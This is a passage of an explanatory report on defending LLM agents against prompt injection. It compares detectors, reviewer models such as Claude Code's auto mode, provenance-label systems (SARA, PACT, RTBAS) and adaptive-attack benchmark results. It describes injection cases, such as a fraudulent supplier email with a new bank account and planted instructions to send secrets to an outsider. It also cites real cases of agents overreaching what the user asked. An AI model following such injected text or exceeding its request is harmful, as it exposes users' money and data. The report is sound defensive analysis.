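A detector is a separate model that reads text before the agent uses it and estimates whether it contains an injection. Most detectors run when the agent reads the text, so they can't take into account the action that follows. Qu and colleagues describe two detectors. PIA-Detection is a small language model trained to recognise injections in documents. PromptArmor uses a general-purpose language model to find and remove injected instructions.

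Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a detector in the company's coding tool that scans files, web pages and command output. If something looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the detector leaves the text in place and adds a warning to treat it as suspect and return to the user's request. A false alarm therefore does less harm than it would if the detector deleted the text, but a persuasive injection still reaches the agent.

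False alarms can make an agent much less useful. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* tested a detector supplied with AgentDojo, again with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. The detector reduced the attack success rate from 15.79% to 3.94%, but the agent completed only 44.2% of ordinary tasks, down from 72.5%. Those tasks contained no attacks, so the drop probably came from the detector flagging harmless text.

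A detector that looks for commands may also find none, as in the supplier's email, while a harmless recipe consists almost entirely of them. If the detector is a language model, it has to read the hostile text, so an attacker can write text that targets both the detector and the agent.

### Reviewers that compare the action with the request

A reviewer is a second model that receives the user's request and the proposed tool call, and decides whether the request covers the call. TaskShield, one early design, checks each call against the user's stated goal. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists "a separate check before dots act" among the protections for dots, the company's always-on agents. Anthropic has published error rates for the reviewer in Claude Code's "auto mode", which it made the default on several subscription plans in August 2026.

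In auto mode, the agent can read and search files and edit those in the project folder without review. Most other actions, such as running commands and fetching web pages, go to the reviewer, which works in two stages:

1. The model gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block the action if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action goes ahead.
2. If it blocks the action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons about it before answering. This second answer is final.

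When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and turns to a person.

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. It measured missed actions on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

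| | Harmless calls blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure comes from cases where the agent was overeager and nobody was attacking it, so it is not a rate of missed attacks. It represents only about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The figure for artificial leaks is closer to a rate of missed attacks.

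In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but read too much into something the user had said. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes, and the reviewer treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

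An imperfect automated reviewer can still be better than the alternative, which is often a tired person clicking "approve". Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew was a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users. Still, the result weakens one argument for labels, because Kolluri and colleagues' comparison relied on people stopping every injected action.

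Auto mode did much worse in an outside test summarised in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The testers wrote 128 scenarios around four jobs, such as deleting old branches of code and restarting services. They varied how specific the request was, how much the action could affect and how risky it was. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that went beyond the request (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 that did not (20%). Some of the overreaching actions never went to the reviewer, but it missed 70% of those that did. besthub.dev notes that Claude Opus, with human checks, decided which actions counted as overreach, and people might well disagree with those verdicts where a request is vague. The gap between 17% and 81% suggests that a reviewer's error rate depends heavily on which actions it has to judge.

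### Hiding the hostile text from the reviewer

Anthropic's auto mode withholds the supplier's email from the reviewer, because the email could mislead the reviewer just as it misled the agent. The reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes everything that tools returned, and it also removes the agent's own explanations so that a misled agent cannot persuade the reviewer.

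Suppose a file tells the agent to post the project's secret settings to a web address "for validation", and the agent tries to do so. The reviewer never sees the file and doesn't need to, because it can see that the user asked for programming work and the agent is trying to send secrets to a stranger. The attacker can't use the file to persuade the reviewer, and has to get the agent to propose a harmful action that looks like something the user asked for.

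Anthropic also tested giving the reviewer different material. The reviewer did worse on the cases of overreach when it was also given the agent's explanations and the tool results. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

The drawback is that the reviewer cannot determine where the details of an action came from. If the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewer has no way to check whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Anthropic accepts this in return for resistance to injections.

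This gap is serious for the supplier's invoice. The reviewer would see the clerk's request to pay the supplier, the tool call that opened the email, and a payment to some account. It could notice if the agent had never looked up the supplier's records. But if the agent had opened both the records and the email, the reviewer could not tell which of them the account number came from. It also would not see a false claim that the finance team had made the phone call, or a true record of that call. Auto mode lets users add their own rules, so a company could have the reviewer block every payment to an account that the clerk had not named. That rule would catch the fraud but also delay many honest payments.

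Ordinary software can fill some of the gap by giving the reviewer facts that the attacker did not write. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with artificial cases, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more information about its environment, such as whether a repository is public. The reviewer's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the updated reviewer caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of the ones that version had caught. For a payment, the equivalent fact would be whether the account number matches the one on file.

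### SARA

SARA, the system in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, gives its reviewer more to work with, while trying to ensure that outside text can never grant permission. It works as follows:

1. SARA turns the user's request into a list of permitted effects, operations and targets.
2. Each time a tool returns text, a separate model reads the text without seeing the request. It records whether the text urges an action and, if so, which tool and arguments it proposes. It does not judge whether the text is malicious.
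3. Once any text has urged an action, SARA reviews every later call that has real effects, along with some calls that only read data.

The review allows a call *c* only if it passes three tests:

Auth(*c*) = *G*(*c*) ∧ *C*(*c*) ∧ *A*(*c*).

*G* requires the call to fall within the user's request. *C* requires any file or other object the call depends on to come from earlier calls that SARA allowed and that succeeded. *A* requires each argument to be supported by the request, those earlier calls or a safe default. A value that outside text first proposed as part of an action does not gain support by appearing again later, so an attacker's address remains unsupported even if the agent saves it in a note and reads it back.

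The researchers compared SARA with other defences, including AIRGuard, which also reviews calls just before they run and takes into account how trustworthy the source and target are. The table gives the results with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. The "tasks" columns show ordinary tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack.

| | AgentDojo tasks | AgentDojo attacks | AgentDyn tasks | AgentDyn attacks |
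|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 72.5% | 15.79% | 65.0% | 16.07% |
| CaMeL | 40.9% | 0.11% | 25.3% | 0.12% |
| AIRGuard | 65.6% | 13.32% | 54.9% | 13.57% |
| SARA | 66.7% | 0.06% | 56.0% | 0.17% |

On AgentDojo, SARA reduced successful attacks from about 557 to two out of 3,528. Its designers do not report a false-alarm rate. The nearest substitute is the drop in the completion rate for ordinary tasks, which ranged from 5.8 to 11.8 percentage points across two benchmarks and two agent models, compared with 15.9 to 39.7 points for CaMeL. SARA's designers ran these tests themselves, on small models that are now old, and AIRGuard might do better in tests run by its own designers. All the attacks followed four fixed templates, so the results are little evidence of how SARA would perform against an attacker who studies it first.

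Another experiment directly supports the argument from context. When the researchers removed the record of earlier permitted calls, the attack rate did not rise, but the agent's task completion rate under attack fell by about 10 percentage points on AgentDojo and 13 on AgentDyn. Without that record, the reviewer could not recognise legitimate details, such as a file identifier the agent had just looked up.

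SARA would probably stop the supplier fraud if the email asked the company to pay into the new account, because the account number would then be part of an action that outside text had proposed. The outcome is less clear if the fraudster only lists the new details under the signature. The paper treats an email address that appears only as contact information as ordinary data, and an account number in a signature looks much the same. If no other text had urged an action, the payment would go through without a full review. The researchers place attacks that work purely through data outside SARA's scope.

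## The case for recording origin early and deciding late

When an email arrives, software can record that it came from outside the company, but whether the company should rely on it depends on what action the agent later proposes. Some designers therefore have software record the origin of each piece of text at ingestion and keep that record attached as the agent copies and combines the text. The software decides what the origin permits only when the agent proposes a tool call.

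FIDES also checks its labels at the tool call, but by then everything its planning model has read shares a single label. Other designs keep records detailed enough for a policy check to trace each part of an action to the text that influenced it.

### How one email can block everything after it

Suppose an assistant uses basic label checks, without FIDES's hidden variables. A clerk asks it to go through the morning's mail. One message is a printer toner advertisement from an unknown firm. It contains no injection, but it comes from outside, so the conversation is now labeled untrusted.

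The clerk then asks the assistant to pay the office rent into the landlord's account on file, and then to move a meeting with the finance director. The policy check blocks both actions. Neither request has anything to do with toner, but the advertisement was in the model's context when it proposed both calls, so both carry the advertisement's label.

*APPA* proves that if a call needs more trust than the conversation has, no further reading, even of trusted material, can unblock it. Security researchers called this problem label creep long before anyone built agents from language models.

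### Dropping the labels of text that made no difference

The assistant would have proposed the same rent payment if it had never seen the advertisement. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, made an early attempt to use this fact. Their procedure keeps only the labels of inputs that shaped the output:

1. The model writes an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, using all the documents in its context *C*.
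2. Software removes every document that does not fit under some less restrictive label *L′*, for instance all the untrusted ones. It then measures how readily the model would still produce the same answer.
3. If the difference is small, the model answers again from the remaining documents, and the new answer gets the label *L′*.

The test in the second step is

*U*(*y* | *x*, *C*) − *U*(*y* | *x*, *C*L′) ≤ λ,

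where *C*L′ is the reduced context, *U* is higher the less the answer surprises the model, and λ is the loss that the designer will tolerate.

The security comes from having the model answer again without the untrusted text in its context, so it holds even if the measurement is wrong. In more than 85% of cases on a set of agent conversations, the procedure gave a less restrictive label than a baseline that asked the model to predict the label itself.

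*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) also tracks influence and gives each label a confidence score between 0 and 1. A score alone protects less than a fresh answer does, because text with a low score may still have shaped the result.

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, applied the same idea to tool calls. Before each step the agent takes, a "dependency screener" estimates which parts of the conversation the step needs. They built two screeners, one from a language model that reads the conversation and the other from a small network that examines a model's attention patterns. The software joins the labels of the parts the screener picked and hides everything whose label is more restrictive than the joined label. The agent then proposes a call from what remains. If the joined label breaks the tool's policy, the software asks the user.

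For the rent payment, the screener should leave out the advertisement, so the software would hide it and the payment would pass. But suppose a user asks an agent to look up a lamington recipe and buy any special ingredients. The shopping list has to come from the web page, so the labels conflict with the policy and the user has to decide.

On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that broke its policies. Without attacks, utility fell by 10% with the language-model screener and by 7.4% with the attention screener. In the Slack suite, where many tasks involve reading a website and acting on it, the agent completed only 22% and 33% of tasks, respectively. These tests had no user to ask, so the software skipped any call that broke a policy. A real user could have approved some of those calls and let the agent complete more tasks.

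Both methods work when the untrusted text is irrelevant. They do much less for a task that needs it.

### PACT's separate rule for each argument

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to the user's manager, whose address is in the request. The page has to influence what the email says, but it should not influence who receives it.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, published in May 2026, built a system called PACT around this distinction. PACT gives every value a provenance tag with three parts:

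π(*v*) = ⟨*O*(*v*), τ(*v*), *B*(*v*)⟩.

*O* is the set of sources that contributed to the value. τ is its trust level. *B* is a list of obligations, meaning checks that the value still has to pass. PACT has four trust levels:

TRUSTED > USER > TOOL_OUTPUT > EXTERNAL.

The label is TRUSTED for constants set by the agent's own software, USER for anything the user typed, TOOL_OUTPUT for structured results from internal tools, and EXTERNAL for web pages, emails, retrieved files and results from outside services.

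When the agent combines two values, PACT merges their tags:

merge(⟨*O*₁, τ₁, *B*₁⟩, ⟨*O*₂, τ₂, *B*₂⟩) = ⟨*O*₁ ∪ *O*₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), *B*₁ ∪ *B*₂⟩.

The result keeps every source and every outstanding obligation, and takes the lower of the two trust levels. PACT resembles FIDES up to this point. PACT's main addition is a contract for each tool that assigns every argument one of six roles.

| Role | Typical arguments | Usual minimum trust |
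|---|---|---|
| Target | recipient, web address, file path, bank account | USER |
| Command | shell command, query that changes data | TRUSTED or USER, depending on the tool |
| Credential | password, access key | TRUSTED |
| Content | message body, summary, report | EXTERNAL is acceptable |
| Selector | filter, object identifier | depends on the tool |
| Control | overwrite flag, mode | a cautious default |

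Just before a call runs, PACT checks each argument *v*ᵢ against its entry in the contract:

- τ(*v*ᵢ) ≥ τᵢ^min: the value has at least the minimum trust for its role.
- *O*(*v*ᵢ) ∩ *F*ᵢ = ∅: none of its sources is on the argument's list of forbidden origins, *F*ᵢ.
- *B*(*v*ᵢ) ∪ *R*ᵢ ⊆ Discharged: somebody or something has carried out all the checks that the value or the argument requires.

In the manager example, the tags for an honest page are

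recipient: ⟨{user}, USER, ∅⟩
body: ⟨{user, web page}, EXTERNAL, ∅⟩.

The recipient is a target and meets the minimum of USER. The body is content, for which EXTERNAL is enough, so PACT allows the call. If the page contains a hidden instruction to send the summary to an outside address and the agent complies, the recipient's tag becomes ⟨{web page}, EXTERNAL, ∅⟩. That is below the minimum, so PACT blocks the call without judging whether the instruction is malicious.

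PACT keeps the list of sources, *O*, as well as the trust level because text can gain trust on its way through other tools. An internal tool might reformat text from a web page and return it as TOOL_OUTPUT. The web page is still in *O*, so a contract that forbids web pages as a source will catch the text. In a controlled test, tracking sources only one step back left utility at 100% but cut the share of attacks stopped from 100% to 80%.

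### Why a single label per call must fail

Fan and colleagues prove that no monitor can handle the manager example if it treats each tool call as a single unit. They compare two calls to the same email tool:

*W*: recipient ← user, body ← web page
*A*: recipient ← web page, body ← web page

*W* is the email the user wanted, and *A* is the attack. A single-unit monitor has one setting for the email tool. On the strict setting, it blocks any call with a low-trust argument. The body has low trust in both calls, so the monitor blocks both *W* and *A*. On the lenient setting, it allows both. Better provenance can't fix this, because the monitor has no way to use it.

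The paper treats FIDES and CaMeL as monitors of this kind, which is unfair to both, since their policies can also set different rules for different arguments. PACT contributes a standard set of roles, and software that drafts the contracts automatically, so nobody has to work out the distinction again for every tool.

The roles do matter. In one AgentDojo test, requiring every argument to have at least USER trust stopped all the attacks, but the agent completed only 14.4% of tasks. Accepting EXTERNAL data for every argument raised this to 18.6% but stopped only 92.6% of attacks. PACT matched the higher completion rate and stopped 96.3% of attacks.

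### What PACT achieves when it has to guess

Fan and colleagues first tested PACT by giving it the correct source of every value. In 17 scenarios that mixed trusted and untrusted data, PACT allowed every legitimate call and blocked every attack. This mainly confirms that PACT's rule works as designed, since they also built the scenarios around the distinction the rule makes.

In practice, the model writes an email address without giving its source, so software has to work out where it came from. PACT looks for an exact match in the user's request or an earlier tool result, then tries rules for common transformations, and finally uses a language model. If the source is uncertain, PACT assumes low trust. Software also drafts the contracts from each tool's description.

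Fan and colleagues tested this automatic version on five models, using all 97 AgentDojo user tasks and 27 injection tasks. These are the results for the three models they describe as strongest. "Security" is the percentage of injection tasks that failed.

| Model | No defence: utility | No defence: security | CaMeL: utility | PACT: utility | PACT: security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 96.3% | 29.9% | 38.1% | 100% |
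| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 96.3% | 28.9% | 42.3% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 88.9% | 30.9% | 46.4% | 100% |

CaMeL also reached 100% security, so PACT completed 8 to 16 percentage points more tasks at the same level of protection. The security figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the undefended agents already resisted 24 to 26 of the 27 injections. The gain in completed tasks is more informative, though PACT still completed 4 to 13 percentage points fewer tasks than an undefended agent.

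The weak point is the software's guessing. On 20 real tools, it identified the right role for 87.1% of arguments and the right provenance for 77.4%. Many of these mistakes only block legitimate calls, because PACT defaults to low trust when a label is uncertain. The dangerous mistake is labelling a tool's output as too trustworthy. Systematic errors also do much more harm than scattered ones. When Fan and colleagues mislabelled half of all roles at random, PACT still stopped 88% of attacks with its backup policies on. When they labelled every target as content, it stopped only 40%.

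### The invoice again

PACT's roles suit the supplier's email well. A bank account is a target, so an account number from the email can't go into a payment. The amount is harder to handle because it also comes from the supplier, and FIDES's strict policy blocked even a legitimate invoice for that reason.

*Trident* (2026) addresses this with the example of a caterer's invoice. The payment rule accepts an untrusted amount under a cap, but the account number has to come from the company's own trusted record of the caterer. A false invoice could still cost the company up to the cap, though the money would go to the real caterer and the company could ask for it back.

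Provenance checks can also miss errors that involve no attacker. Suppose a user asks an agent to send the quarterly summary to "my manager", and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. The source is reliable but the address is wrong. By default, PACT would block every address from the directory, including the correct one, because tool output ranks below the user's own words. A company would therefore probably set PACT to trust its directory, and PACT would then allow the wrong address too.

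Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, call such values "trusted-but-unauthorized". Their system, IntentFlow, turns the request into a list of what the user authorised, then checks each sensitive argument against that list and the argument's provenance. A hand-made directory translates phrases such as "my manager" into addresses.

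In 50 test cases where the wrong value came from trusted material, checking provenance alone let through all 50. IntentFlow let through none, and it completed all 50 matching legitimate tasks. A stricter check, which required every value to appear word for word in the request, also stopped all 50 wrong values but rejected 16 of the legitimate tasks. The researchers gave IntentFlow a correct list of what the user had authorised, so the test does not measure how often it would misread a request.

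AuthGraph, which Wang and Li (2026) describe in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, makes a similar comparison. It uses a separate context, containing no outside text, to work out what the user authorised, including where each argument should come from. It then compares this with where the arguments actually came from. If a user asks an agent to schedule whatever meetings Maria requests, Maria's email would be an authorised source for the time and the room, but not for an instruction to send her a file.

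### Who may raise trust

Someone will eventually want to use low-trust data where high trust is required, as when the supplier really has changed banks. *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017), a paper on security labels, defines endorsement as treating information as more trustworthy than the information that influenced it. The security of these designs depends largely on who can endorse data, and especially on whether a language model can.

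In RTBAS, the screening model can only add restrictions. If an attacker fools the screener into ignoring a malicious email, the software hides the email, including the injection, from the agent. If the attacker instead persuades the screener that the email is important, the software marks the conversation as untrusted and asks the user for approval. At most, the attacker can deprive the agent of information it needed or make the user answer needless questions. Those questions can still do some harm, because people who see too many approval prompts stop reading them.

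An attacker gains more by fooling a model that can approve calls as well as block them. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns what normal tool calls look like, including where their arguments usually come from. It allows or blocks the clear cases automatically and sends the rest to a language model, which reads the user's request and short excerpts of the outside text. If that model approves, the call runs. On AgentDojo and AgentDyn, the system blocked 94.3% of injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs. But an attacker can still get a malicious call to run if it is classed as ambiguous and the attacker's text in the excerpts convinces the model to approve it.

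*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) explains why a second model's opinion is a poor basis for endorsement. Suppose a user asks an agent to install a package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds the name "termcolor" in a forum post. The agent could ask another model whether this is the right package, but an attacker can choose a name meant to persuade that model, such as one containing "this-is-the-right-package".

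They therefore require that the value not influence the test it has to pass. A component that has not seen the value first works out what it should be, using only trusted sources such as the user's request, a contact book or the planning model's own knowledge. Ordinary software then checks whether the two match. An attacker can make this check fail but can't get a value of their choosing through it. The clerk can check the supplier's new account in the same way, by calling the number on file, asking for the account number, and comparing it with the one in the email.

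Seip and colleagues tested this on agents that operate a computer through its screen. In 78 tasks, the attacker replaced a value the agent needed with another of the same kind, such as the address of a lookalike colleague. With Qwen3.8-27B as the planner, 43.6% of these attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent in at least one of three runs, and none succeeded against theirs. The two agents completed about the same share of the tasks, 53.4% and 50.9%.

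The protection reduced task completion more when nobody was attacking. On a set of 99 ordinary tasks, the protected agent completed 50.5%, compared with 90.9% for the unprotected one. Some values cannot be checked against an independent source. If a user asks for a laptop that meets some condition, the seller's description may be the only evidence that it does.

In the same paper, Seip and colleagues also dispute that FIDES can safely show its planner a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email. They argue that even one bit can send the planner down the wrong branch of its plan.

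Designers can also limit how much each endorsement covers:

- *One use of one value.* In Santos-Grueiro (2026), *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, a model may propose a value from untrusted text, but only trusted code can release it, and only into one named field. An error log can supply the path of the file that needs fixing. It can't supply the statement that somebody has approved the fix. PACT's most detailed contracts work similarly, with certificates that apply only to certain roles and leave the value's original sources on record.
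- *One call.* *APPA* lets a person, a fixed rule or a model approve a call that the labels would block. The approval covers that exact call and leaves the conversation's label unchanged, and a mandate set in advance limits what each approver may allow. An attacker who deceives a model approver gains one call, of a kind that the company had already decided to leave to the model.
- *A whole document.* Kolluri and colleagues let the user endorse an email before the planning model reads it. If it contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals. The user would also be endorsing an eleventh item that an attacker had hidden in the email.

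The attacker may also try to trigger an endorsement instead of influencing its result. Garby and colleagues' programming language for agents rules this out. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), if untrusted data led the program to the endorsement step, the value stays marked untrusted after endorsement.

### PACE

The designs so far record a verdict or a fact about text that is mostly data. Agents also load "skills", which are reusable packages of code and written instructions. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) argues that reviewing a skill once and then trusting it often can't work.

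Their example is a skill whose code only sends an email, with written instructions for the model on composing the message. Two versions share this code, but one specifies a fixed template and the other instructs the model to include a password from its context. A reviewer whose evidence looks the same for both versions has to give them the same verdict, so a reviewer who never clears a leaking skill can't clear the safe one either. The theorem does not apply if the reviewer has evidence that distinguishes them. When it does apply, the system has to check the actual email before sending it.

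PACE makes two checks at that point. The first looks for a path in the recorded provenance from untrusted or secret data to a harmful effect. The second lists the call's effects, such as which file it changes or who receives a message, and compares them with permissions derived only from the user's authenticated request. PACT mainly checks whether an argument's source suits its role, while PACE also checks whether the user's request covers the effect, as IntentFlow does.

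Li and colleagues tested the two checks separately on a subset of AgentDojo, using Qwen-3.8-27B. Each check alone cut the attack success rate from 37.4% to zero. The provenance check did so by blocking nearly everything, and utility fell from 76.8% to 13.6%. With the permission check alone, utility was 64.6%. The full system reached 67.2%, partly because a call blocked by the provenance check can still go ahead if the permission check approves it. Because of that exception, the tested system lacks the formal guarantee against harmful paths that PACE's stricter version has.

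Across eight full benchmarks and three models, PACE had the lowest attack rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14, while utility fell by at most three percentage points. But on the subset of AgentDyn that the researchers used to test the components, utility fell from 66.7% to 33.3%.

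## How each approach fares against attackers who adapt

Nearly all the attack results so far come from injections written before the defence existed. AgentDojo supplies its own injections, and SARA was tested against four fixed templates. A criminal with money at stake would learn how the defence works, see which attempts fail, and adjust the next one. Security researchers call this an adaptive attack.

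### What a fixed set of attacks measures

Suppose a company tests an email filter on last year's fraudulent emails, and it catches 99% of them. A fraudster with access to the same filter can keep rewriting an email until it gets through, then send only that version. The company needs to know how long that rewriting would take, which a test on old emails doesn't measure.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) collects several cases of defenses that did well in early tests and much worse in harder ones. Attention Tracker, a detector, separated injections from harmless text perfectly on standard benchmarks. On a harder set of tests it missed 69% of injections, and it missed all of them once the attackers made a trivial adjustment. The designers of StruQ and SecAlign, two methods for training a model to ignore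 instructions in data, had reported attack success rates near zero. On the same harder tests, adaptive attacks succeeded about 100% of the time against StruQ and 88% of the time against SecAlign.

The clearest evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Milad Nasr and colleagues published in October 2025. They adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success in their original evaluations. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and human attackers reached 100%.

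The attacks defeated defences that work in quite different ways. They got past PromptGuard and Model Armor, which are detectors, more than 90% of the time each. They succeeded 96% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, and more than 95% of the time against Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions.

Spotlighting is in effect a trust label whose effect depends on the model, and it did no better than the detectors. All twelve defences work on the model or on the text it reads. Their failure is therefore little evidence about labels that software enforces, or about a reviewer that never sees the hostile text, such as the one in Claude Code's auto mode.

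### Repeated attempts

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each try has the same chance *p* of success, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With a 2% chance per try, 15 tries give 1 − 0.98^15, or about 26%.

Real tries are not independent, and measured rates usually climb more slowly than the formula predicts. In the table below, the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from a Gray Swan test that Narisetty and colleagues cite. The others come from Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5, which reports the tests Anthropic ran before releasing the model.

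| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The main reason is that an agent's weaknesses are concentrated in certain tasks. If an agent always falls for an attack on one task in 50 and never on the other 49, attackers succeed on 2% of tasks whether they try each task once or 15 times.

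Opus 5 came close to this pattern when it operated a computer through its screen. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. All the successes were in a single scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts succeeded. If they had been spread at random, about nine of the scenarios would have had at least one.

This is reassuring for the other 13 scenarios but not for that one, because an attacker who finds the weak spot can keep returning to it. The formula also assumes that the hundredth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first, but an adaptive attacker learns from the 99 failures before it.

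### Newer models on the same benchmark

Gray Swan, a security company, runs public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents. It worked with the British and American governments' AI institutes and with developers to turn the results into the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark. Gray Swan selects attacks that worked against several models and replays them against new models in coding, tool-calling and computer-use tasks. The attackers' goals include stealing data and moving money.

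The first version had 1,130 attacks. Gray Swan later added attacks from newer competitions, bringing the total to about 1,800. The table shows the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. It combines the July figures with those in two September system cards, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Model | First version | Extended version |
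|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |

Figures in the same column are reasonably comparable. Anthropic reports 1,804 attacks for the extended version and OpenAI reports 1,810, and both sets draw on the same competitions. OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on, while the Claude models ran without protections specific to prompt injection, so the set-up probably did not favour Claude. Both companies cut their rates by more than two-thirds from one model to the next. Newer models have since come out, including Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

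The figures for Opus 4.5 do not belong in this table because they come from a different benchmark, and the 63.0% figure is for 100 attempts. Comparing it with Opus 5's 2.0% would give a misleading impression of a roughly thirtyfold improvement.

Comparing rates across each row is more informative. Opus 5's rate more than doubled on the extended version, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose by about a third. The test conditions also changed. By September, Anthropic's tests included its practice of handing some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, when a filter suspects a cyberattack, and OpenAI may have tested a later version of Sol. Still, both rates rose, as one would expect if attackers had improved and the models had not.

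Even the extended version is a fixed set. Anthropic also leaves out models that competitors attacked directly, because attacks tailored to a model work better against it. Its figures therefore measure how well a model resists attacks developed against other models.

OpenAI also tested its models against GPT-Red, its own automated attacker, and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of the indirect injections and GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79%. Because OpenAI uses GPT-Red to train its models, some of that gain may be specific to the kinds of attack GPT-Red produces. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that these percentages count successful attempts in OpenAI's test environments and do not give the probability of a breach in real use.

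### The same models against a stronger attacker

Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", and also tests its models with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves with practice. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against the latest models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario.

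For the September system card, Gray Swan added a stronger version of Shade, which it had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before acting. The last column gives the results with Anthropic's detectors added.

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, detectors on |
|---|---|---|---|
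| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |

Opus 5 looked much safer than either Fable model against the earlier attacker but was the least safe of the four models against the stronger one. A low attack success rate against the earlier attacker therefore did not predict which models would hold up best against the stronger one. The detectors cut the rate for Opus 5 by four-fifths, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios for Opus 5 and in 36 of the 40 for Fable 5.1.

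These conditions are deliberately harsh. The attacker practised on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas a real attacker does not usually know how the target has set up its agent. Making 200 attempts would also give a security team plenty of chances to notice the attack. Anthropic regards the result as a stress test rather than a forecast.

The 56.9% figure for Fable 5.1 also needs qualifying, because it combines results from two models. Anthropic's filter sent about 64% of the requests to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was on one of those, so attacks on Opus 4.8 must have worked roughly nine times out of ten. None worked on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That record is impressive, but the filter did not choose those requests at random, and it may have sent the most dangerous attacks to the older model. Customers get the two models together, so 56.9% is the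 better guide to the product without its detectors, though it is a poor measure of Fable 5.1 alone.

Anthropic's best results are for agents that use a web browser. In July, injections succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 of 129 scenarios without extra safeguards and in none with auto mode on. In September, they succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 10 of 110 scenarios without extra safeguards and again in none with auto mode on. But the September testers had developed their attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so nobody had adapted them to auto mode. The July zero is also statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 2% of scenarios.

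Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat auto mode's detectors and its reviewer independently. If the detectors missed 20% of attacks and the reviewer missed 10%, the two together would miss 2%, provided their misses were unrelated. But the misses may well be related, because some attacks are hard for both layers. The supplier's email, for example, contains no command and leads to a payment that looks like what the clerk asked for. An adaptive attacker would look for attacks of that kind.

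### A fixed check under adaptive attack

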